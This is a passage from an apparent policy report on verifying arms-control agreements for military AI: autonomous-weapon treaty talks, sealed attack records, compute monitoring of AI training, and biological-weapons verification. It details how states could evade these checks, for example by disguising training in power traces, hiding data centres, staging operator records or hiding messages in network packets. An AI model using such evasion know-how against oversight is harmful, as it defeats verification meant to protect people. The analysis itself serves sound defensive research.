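The parties met again in November for their five-yearly review conference. Campaigners wanted it to open treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel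 opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, whose army depends heavily on drones, supported, or was at least open to, a binding protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported.

The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Under the mandate, the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reported, although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

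The body will therefore probably have no binding rule to verify before 2028. States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere without waiting for consensus, as they did with landmines in the 1990s, but the main developers of autonomous weapons could decline to join. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to many news reports, the United States does not prohibit its own development or use of these weapons.

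### Why inspectors can't check in advance

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify. Altmann notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. But too many countries already own armed drones and will not give them up.

If a treaty bans only autonomy, the same hardware can be legal or illegal depending on its software, so inspectors would have to read the software. Armies would consider that far too intrusive. Even if an army agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, it could load another version as soon as they left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself.

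In 2013 he and Gubrud still expected that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need large development and test programmes, which are hard to hide. Their argument, which resembles Nitze's about hidden missiles, is still somewhat convincing for swarms built to destroy ships or tanks, but less so for simple weapons. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) mentions hobbyists who have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. An army at war can also test new software in combat, where a test looks like any other attack.

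Mittelsteadt thinks inspectors need to see much less than Altmann assumes. In a large drone, they could examine only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If the command to fire can reach that part only from a human operator, the rest of the software can stay secret. He calls the parts open to inspection "verification zones", and proposes a small checkpoint program that blocks unauthorised commands from the closed parts. He concedes that armies would probably have to redesign their drones for this, which could take many years.

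This would work better for a drone that launches missiles than for a small one that explodes on impact. The small drone attacks by steering into its target, so inspectors would have to see the steering software, which an army would particularly want to keep secret.

Mittelsteadt suggests using hashes to catch software changes made after a visit. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file is altered, but does not reveal the file's contents. With a good hash function, nobody can realistically write different software that gives the same hash. Inspectors would keep the hash of the software they had approved and compare it with a newly calculated hash at the next visit. A device on the drone could also calculate the hash regularly and transmit it to them.

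But inspectors can learn from a new hash only that the software has changed. Armies often update drone software for legitimate reasons, such as to counter a new kind of jamming, and each update would require another inspection. Someone could also switch on a built-in autonomy setting without changing the program. The device also has to hash the software that is actually running, but a cheat would try to feed it a stored copy of the approved version.

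Anti-tamper techniques make software difficult to alter or understand. One scrambles the code so that inspectors can keep a working copy for comparison without learning how it works. Mittelsteadt reported in 2021 that experts needed only about a day to undo the best scrambling then available. A more basic difficulty is that these techniques normally protect an owner against outsiders, but here the suspected cheat is the owner, who has the drone, the original code and the engineers who wrote it.

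Mittelsteadt's last suggestion uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that unshielded electronics give off as they run. The pattern depends on the code, so a sensor could learn what is normal for an inspected drone and report anything unfamiliar. He cites research in which a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, and he names several possible causes of them, including worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming, which is common in war zones. The sensor is also still hypothetical, and shielding could block the radiation it relies on.

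All of these methods begin with a visit where the army opens up part of its weapon. They could help states that want to reassure each other, but they would help much less against a government that has decided to cheat.

### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking the attack instead of the weapon. The army records every attack and keeps the record secret, but gives the body a hash of it soon afterwards. Months later, when the record has lost its military value, the body can ask to see it and use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

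Suppose a drone operator fires a missile at a truck. The scheme would work like this:

1. Before any fighting, the army registers the drone with the body. The drone and its control station each carry a "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, so that anyone can check what it does.
2. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves with physical keys. The drone will not fire without them.
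3. The operator picks the truck and orders the strike. The control station saves what was on the screen, the commands, and a film of the operator's hands on the controls. The army keeps this record.
4. The station's glass box calculates a hash of the record and adds the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
5. The station sends the identifier to the drone over their radio link, and the drone's glass box stores it. That box also saves the time at which the missile left and a hash of the drone's own data.
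6. Inspectors collect the hashes from both boxes during regular visits, or the army sends them through a secure channel.
7. The body later chooses some attacks, at random or because it has doubts, and asks for the original records. Altmann thinks that it should rarely have to wait much longer than a year.

The body then recalculates the hash. If it matches the one collected earlier, the army has handed over the record it sealed at the time. The order must also come before the launch to have caused it. The station's identifier in the drone's box shows that the station and the drone were in contact.

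The timing check needs two clocks that agree closely. If a launch follows an order by half a second, a clock error of one second could make the launch appear to come first, so that a compliant attack looks like a violation.

Altmann argues that armies would have to add very little, because they already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. This is plausible for a drone that costs millions, but less so for the small ones costing a few hundred dollars that Russia and Ukraine both use in their war. According to Kallenborn, each country has built and fielded more than a million drones.

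A thief who stole the body's collection of hashes could learn from the time stamps how many attacks an army had made and when, so Gubrud and Altmann slightly overstate the protection when they say the thief would learn nothing useful. Collecting the hashes less often would reduce the problem.

An honest army would benefit from taking part, because it could refute a false accusation without revealing its software. But in 2024, eleven years after the original paper, Altmann wrote that the scheme still needed further research and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

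### How many records to open

Inspectors could check a random sample of attack records, as they do with cans in a nuclear store. Suppose an army recorded 5,000 attacks in a year, and that in 100 of them, or 2%, no human chose the target. If inspectors opened 150 records at random, the chance that the sample included at least one of these violations would be about 1 − 0.98^150, or 95%. On average, it would include three.

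| Violations among 5,000 attacks | Chance that 150 records include at least one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (2%) | 95% | about 150 |
| 50 (1%) | 78% | about 290 |
| 10 (0.2%) | 26% | about 1,300 |
| 1 (0.02%) | 3% | 4,750 |

A random sample can reveal a regular practice but is likely to miss a single terrible attack. To find that attack, somebody has to suspect it and ask for its record. The number of attacks in the war has little effect on how many records inspectors need to sample. With a million attacks and the same 2% rate, 150 records would still give about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

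These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every violation they see. In practice they will miss some, and they will also mistake some lawful attacks for violations. If they did this with 1% of lawful records, an army that had obeyed the rule in every attack would still have a 78% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in a sample of 150 records. So before it accused a government, the body would again need an independent second check, for example against wreckage or film from witnesses.

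### How an army could cheat

A random sample covers only the attacks that the army recorded, and the army could keep some drones off the register or remove their glass boxes. Inspectors would visit bases to look for such drones. Altmann also proposes that the body interview witnesses and search the internet for signs of unrecorded attacks. Registration itself is the best answer, because once every armed drone must carry a glass box, the wreck of one without a box is evidence of a violation, and nobody has to prove that the drone was autonomous.

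But investigators must reach the wreck and know that it is genuine. The attacker's enemy is most likely to collect it and has a motive to tamper with it. The body could also count drones as the IAEA counts nuclear material, and check whether the missing ones match the recorded attacks. In a war like Ukraine's, where armies lose drones to jamming and crashes every day, such accounts would have large gaps even if everyone were honest.

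An army could also stage its recordings, because a hash proves only that nobody changed the record after sealing it. The station has to seal the record before the drone fires, which makes forgery harder because a forger would need to invent the operator's video without knowing what the drone's camera was about to record.

A sham operator is much easier to arrange. The computer chooses every target and a real person presses the button each time, so every part of the record is genuine. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person made the decision is difficult. They suggest that the operator take one deliberate action to select a target and another to fire, at least when more than one target is on the screen. Investigators could also measure how long the operator looked at each target and count the refusals. An operator who approved hundreds of targets in a night, each within two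 seconds, and rejected none would have trouble claiming to have chosen them.

Jamming causes problems even for honest armies. If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, the rule requires the drone not to attack, even though this is when an army has most to gain from letting the drone choose. If the link fails after the choice, the attack is lawful, but the drone may never receive the identifier, which the scheme sends just after the order to attack. The scheme could instead send an identifier as soon as the operator picks the target, with the drone built so that it cannot attack without one. The station would also need to log when it lost contact. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a thin optical fibre, which the enemy cannot jam.

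Drones that explode on impact destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. A cheater would then have to fool only one box instead of two, which removes much of the value of comparing them. A jammed drone could not send its last data. Altmann lists the rules for such weapons as unfinished work. This is the scheme's biggest weakness, because these drones are cheap, numerous and already good at flying the last stretch without a pilot.

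### Evidence from the battlefield

If a state never joined the scheme or withheld its records, investigators would have only what they could observe or collect themselves. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, has listed signs that a weapon acted by itself.

If a weapon responded to a new threat much faster than any person could, a person probably did not make the decision. Measuring the response time requires sensors that were operating during the attack. Scale is another sign, since hundreds of drones are unlikely to have a pilot each. Drones that follow preprogrammed routes can look just as coordinated, so Kallenborn gives more weight to a swarm that adapts when something unexpected happens.

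Wreckage can contain flight logs, images and video. A drone that cannot receive commands may still have attacked a target that a human chose, because a long-range drone can fly without any link to coordinates entered before launch. Kallenborn would treat the inability to receive commands as strong evidence of autonomy, but by itself it seems weaker than that. Investigators would also need to show that the drone had a camera or another sensor, and software for finding targets.

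Kallenborn thinks that finding an AI chip in a weapon's wreckage proves little, but that not finding one is strong evidence against autonomy. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about what a missing chip shows, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run the AI in a small drone. His caution seems right, since most of the wrecks in a war like Ukraine's would come from small drones.

Military drones are also harder to examine than shop-bought ones. Investigators often have no reference copy of the parts and software for comparison. The drone may encrypt its data or have a mechanism for destroying that data. Kallenborn expects forensic work to provide useful clues, especially when combined with military orders, intercepted messages and other evidence, but not to settle most cases alone.

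In March 2021 a UN report alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology. Even the quoted phrase leaves it unclear whether a human controlled the attack, since a pilot can also engage a target remotely.

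Kallenborn's signs do not resolve the dispute. No public evidence gives the drones' reaction times or describes a swarm too large for human pilots. Finding a receiver or an AI chip in the wreckage would not settle it either, because the Kargu-2 can operate with or without a human choosing its targets. A log of the drone's operating mode might settle it, but no such log is public.

Sealed records might have answered the question, but the body's investigators would first have needed to know whether Libyans or Turks operated the drones before they could demand a record from either state. Forces fighting for the government in Tripoli, which had Turkish support, reportedly used the drones. No treaty on autonomous weapons existed at the time, so neither state was violating one.

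### Software that only recommends targets

A rule about autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends a target to a human. Conn et al. (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that such software may greatly increase civilian deaths, and that regulators who focus on autonomous weapons may overlook it.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, as it stands, would miss most of these cases because it records what happens at the controls of an uncrewed weapon. A different computer may recommend the target days before the strike, and a piloted aircraft may carry out the strike. The record of that strike would accurately show that a human chose the target, but it would omit the recommendation.

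An army could seal another record when an officer decides whether to approve a recommendation. It would contain what the software proposed, the evidence on the screen, the officer's decision and the time it took. The army would link it to the record of any strike that followed. Software of this kind can log all of this easily. With such records, investigators could have checked the report that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name that Lavender had marked, and found out how often officers rejected one.

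The record's contents would be far more sensitive than a drone's video, because they could expose informants and intercepted calls. The record would still be unsafe to release after a year. Gubrud and Altmann propose letting a state reveal only selected details of an attack. An army could do this here by hashing each part of the record separately, then disclosing the times and decisions while withholding the names and sources.

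The body would still lack a rule to apply, because no treaty says how long a human must think, or how much of the evidence they must read, before approving a strike. If the records showed that officers had approved 98 of 100 recommendations, each in under half a minute, this would suggest that they were barely checking the software's work. But the officers could reply that the software was usually right, or that they had studied the same people the week before.

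## What monitoring computing power can and cannot show

The body could also look at how states make AI models, before anyone uses one in an attack. Most proposals for this concentrate on compute, because the largest training runs need electricity and advanced chips in amounts that are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, continuously draw about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and the biggest runs use many times that number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the few companies that production of such chips depends on: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

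Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so researchers have proposed agreements that would limit the computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No treaty contains such a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a figure. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while two others would allow a thousand times more. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), so the strictest limit would have prohibited training them.

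### Ten ways to look

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, and group them by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Method | Needs | What it could reveal | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | No consent | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | No consent | Hidden sites and projects | Employ few people and keep them quiet |
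| Energy monitoring | No consent | Heavy power use | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| Customs data | No consent | Unusual imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | No consent | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Entry | The number and type of chips | Hide hardware, falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Entry | How many chips a factory can make | Hide production lines |
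| AI developer inspections | Entry | Code, training records, worries among staff | Do the work in an organisation that is not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Special hardware | Chips that have moved | Fake the location |
| Chip-based reporting | Special hardware | Forbidden uses of a chip | Alter the chip's built-in software |

Chips need electricity to compute, and Wasil and colleagues think that an accurate reading of the power entering a data centre would give a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps only good enough to catch large violations. The estimate is rough because an old chip does far fewer operations than a new one for the same electricity, and some of the power goes to cooling. A large, steady load also does not prove that a site trains AI, since it could come from a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has counted 137 of these mines in America,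 some of them drawing up to 500 MW.

Whistleblowers have a good record in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But a government could stop its scientists from contacting the international body, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person.

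Inspectors who can enter a building could do much of what IAEA inspectors do now. They could check chips' serial numbers against a declared inventory, or count the lithography machines in a chip factory to work out the most it could produce. But to find out what the chips have been computing, inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs the owner can't falsify.

A trusted server could estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. This can identify the chip's region but not its building. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a thief who extracts the key can make another computer answer instead. Nvidia set a modest precedent for chip-based reporting when it designed graphics cards to detect and restrict mining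 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners, who had much less money than a state, eventually found ways around the restriction.

### How small a hidden data centre can be

Satellites work well for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Cooling explains the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

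The 10 MW boundary rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

Sales records also leave a gap. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably scattered among small, harmless owners, but a tenth of that million would be enough to train a frontier model, one of the most advanced.

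*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the newest chips. Engineers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a state could divide a large run among centres of perhaps 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention. Dividing the run would not help the state evade inspectors who knew where every chip was.

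### Six layers of checking

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle do the whole job if somebody built it fully:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they compute
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, which measure things like power use
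- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Logs inside the chips would provide the most information, but both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Using several layers helps for the same reason that a second, independent check removes most false alarms.

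Some of these layers depend on compute accounting. The operator declares every job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to all the work the centre could have done. For example, a hypothetical centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 7 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for an H100, those hours could be enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared work. This is under the strictest proposed limit, but four such months would exceed it. Even a gap of under 3% is therefore too large if inspectors let it recur.

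Scher and Thiergart estimate how long some of these tools would take to build and introduce. A register of chips, their owners and locations could exist within a year. A system that tracks chips by the timing of their replies would take two to four years. A tamper-proof box containing a chip and a small processor that enforces agreed rules would take two to five years. They have little confidence in these figures, which assume political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. Without that will, even the register might take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build.

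*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for a network tap, which sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and hashes everything that passes. As with sealed attack records, the operator keeps the data until the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator must then produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work explains it. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

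The device would also rewrite spare fields in each packet of data and change the packets' timing, because a cheat could hide messages in either. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards would still have to prevent anyone from walking out with a disk. By the proposal's estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. Repeating a declared job exactly is also an unsolved problem, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they run the same job twice.

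### Telling training from other work

An inspector may be able to recognise training from a building's power use, without seeing the model. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through each batch of examples together and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. The pattern is much less regular when a model answers questions from the public, because requests arrive at irregular times.

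In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished between training a model, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before.

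They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The most successful disguise was to train only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between stretches of ordinary use. The software caught it 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when weights change raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote the rule after studying the disguise, so it might not catch a cheat who studied the rule before designing a disguise.

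A chip's built-in sensors would be cheaper to use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy in detecting training from their readings, though this fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. But the operator's own software reads these sensors, so it could send inspectors old readings recorded during permitted work.

Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

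One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms that appear on only a few chips. Even so, a system that works on one chip needs a lot more development before it can monitor a whole data centre.

The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would not have noticed, because false alarms fell. A test run of ordinary training would not have exposed the tampering either, because the monitor still detected ordinary training. Inspectors would have to be sure of what the chips were doing during the recording.

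A single meter on the cable feeding the whole building would be much less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still detected 87% of these disguised runs, while wrongly flagging about one honest centre in a thousand. The disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

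Kimpson and colleagues had no real data centre to measure, so they simulated all the power readings in that study. They note that the method could fail because some legitimate computing has a similar power pattern, or because a large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the signal. Data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid, so inspectors might have to put a second meter between the battery and the chips. A state might also be willing to pay double for a model that it thinks will win a war.

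Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model's text answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that answers can still leave each group but large-scale training across groups becomes very inefficient. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access to check it.

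None of these methods can show whether a model is used for medicine or for targeting. Someone would have to test the model itself on a computer that both sides trust not to leak it, and no rival states have such a computer.

### Data centres on military bases

Inspectors have usually distinguished permitted weapons from forbidden ones by taking measurements. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test that experts would accept as conclusive. Computing power can at least be measured, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to track how much of it each country uses for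 military AI, much as inspectors now track nuclear material.

But the inspectors would first have to decide which compute is military. Help Net Security notes that the defence company Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. A company could train a model in a commercial data centre for civilian customers, then give the army a copy to adapt, so nearly all of the compute would be civilian. This helps the body in one respect, because the largest training runs behind military systems may take place in commercial buildings, where inspectors are more likely to be let in.

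An army that runs its own chips on its own base is harder to check than one that rents computing power from a cloud company, which can report a suspicious customer. A power meter outside the fence could not separate the chips' power use from that of radars and workshops, and the army may consider the base's power use secret.

One compromise would be to cap the number of chips on each exempt military base and let inspectors count them without examining what they compute. There is a precedent for inspecting military bases in the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 visits a year to count warheads on missiles and bombers. The two countries paused these visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

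The cap would have to be low. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, 1,000 chips in about ten months, and 100 chips in about eight years. Armies also use powerful computers for weather forecasts, codebreaking and nuclear simulations, so many would want more than 100. If the exemption covered whole bases without a cap, a state could do its forbidden training run there. Counting chips would reveal a base with far too many, but would probably miss any that a state hid in a container elsewhere.

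### Three calculations

The value of this monitoring depends on how much compute a dangerous activity needs. The figures below are illustrative and again assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

| Activity | Operations (FLOP) | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | about 145 days |
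| Training a small model to recognise targets | 10^20 | 1 | about 3 days |
| Writing a million posts | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1 | about 1 hour, or 11 hours at a tenth of the efficiency |

The frontier model requires 5 × 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^19 operations a second, 100,000 chips would take 12.5 million seconds, or nearly five months, and draw about 100 MW throughout. A state could spread the chips over 20 sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to spot reliably, but to stay hidden it would still have to buy all 100,000 without appearing in the sales records.

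Training the target-recognition model takes 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP), which one chip can do in about three days. The compute for one frontier run would train five million such models. The lowest threshold for monitoring training in any of the eight proposals is 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times what this model requires, so none of the proposals would detect its training. An army could also train the model more slowly on an ordinary gaming computer, or adapt a published model with even less compute.

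AI models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. A million posts of 100 tokens each need 1.6 × 10^18 operations, or 4,000 seconds on one chip. Chips are often much less efficient when generating text, so the table also gives a slower figure. For accounts that reply to other people, the model must also process those people's posts. If it processed a hundred times as much text as it generated, one chip would finish in under seven weeks at the lower efficiency, and ten chips in under five days. Satellites, power meters and chip registers would not pick out such a small amount of computing.

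Compute monitoring can therefore cover the training of the most capable general-purpose models. Among the dangers in this report, it helps most with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is largely about what such models can do. It is almost no help with mass-produced propaganda or drone targeting software. If an army uses a large model to advise commanders, monitoring might reveal the model's training but not the advice it gives.

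### If the worst abilities appear first in the largest models

Supporters of compute monitoring can accept these calculations and still argue that it covers the most important cases, because the most dangerous abilities may appear first in frontier models. Evidence from 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI rated one model "Critical" for cyber capability, and Anthropic thought another could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both were among the most advanced models of their time. If governments knew when somebody was training the next such model, they could demand tests before its release and use the time to repair software or prepare vaccines.

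The usual objection to monitoring computing power is that open-weight models catch up with monitored ones within months. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private computers. If open-weight models do catch up that quickly, monitoring gains only a few months. That may be enough time to repair some important software, but it is very little time to prepare for a new pathogen.

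Open-weight models are a weaker objection to monitoring computing power than they first appear, because training one near the frontier also takes a large run. Inspectors could detect that run as well, and an agreement could require the developer to test the model before publishing it. But every country able to train such a model would have to take part, and a single careless release would be permanent, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

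Monitoring also gets harder over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, and 1,000 chips could train it in six months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of the system most likely to fail as compute requirements fall. The body could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but it would then have to monitor many more sites, most of them harmless.

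## Detecting biological weapons work that uses AI

Compute monitoring could warn governments that somebody is training a model able to help with biological weapons. Anyone using the model would still have to make the weapon in a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned making such weapons for half a century, but it has no inspectors to check for violations.

### A ban that depends on purpose

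The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties (The Washington Times, 2025). They promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. Under the convention's general purpose criterion, a state may keep dangerous organisms and related equipment only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose (Richard Guthrie, *The BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). The convention has no list of forbidden organisms.

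The criterion remains useful because it covers organisms nobody has discovered yet, including any an AI model might design. But compliance is very hard to verify by inspection. A laboratory testing vaccines against a deadly disease has to keep the organism that causes it, and so does a laboratory preparing to spread the disease. Both also need sealed rooms and trained staff, so an inspector could see all of this and still not know what the work was for.

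Counting material doesn't help much either. MP-IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, notes doubts about applying the accounting methods of other weapons treaties to biology. Stored plutonium stays the same weight between inspections, but living organisms multiply, so a count that was accurate at one inspection may be wrong by the next.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme. In 1979 an organism leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and caused a lethal outbreak. An American official's account in New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the deaths at more than 100. A 1994 study by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues identified 66 deaths.

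Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found this plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and his team could work in the city. They plotted where the victims had been on the likely day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

The wider programme came to light mainly because people disclosed it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Russia then let American and British experts visit some civilian institutes, but never its military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. The same official, whose account the National Defense University also carries, complains that Russia has never properly declared the programme's end and that Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it ever existed. This is one government's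 view of a rival. A missing declaration does not prove that the work continues, but more than thirty years after Yeltsin's admission, no outsider has been able to check whether it does.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In the 1990s the parties to the convention negotiated a protocol that would have provided inspectors. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send an initial declaration to a new organisation, with 60 days as one possible deadline. Later drafts added visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches.

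The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide the work or pass it off as medicine, but would expose American biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that no inspectorate catches everyone, and that governments would find it harder to misuse laboratories they had to declare and open to visitors.

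The American argument about cheats fits the nuclear record, in which routine inspections missed undeclared sites. It is weaker for a programme like the Soviet one, much of which ran in large institutes with a civilian cover. Visits might not have exposed those institutes, but they would have forced staff to keep a detailed cover story consistent for years.

The worry about secrecy was also genuine. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. The US government considered this defensive and therefore legal. A Russian inspector who found the bomblet would hardly have agreed, and an American inspector would have been just as suspicious of one in Russia.

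The American position softened slowly. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) urged delegations to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" and explore new ways to improve compliance. A year later the parties set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda.

### The American proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a document explaining the idea, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years.

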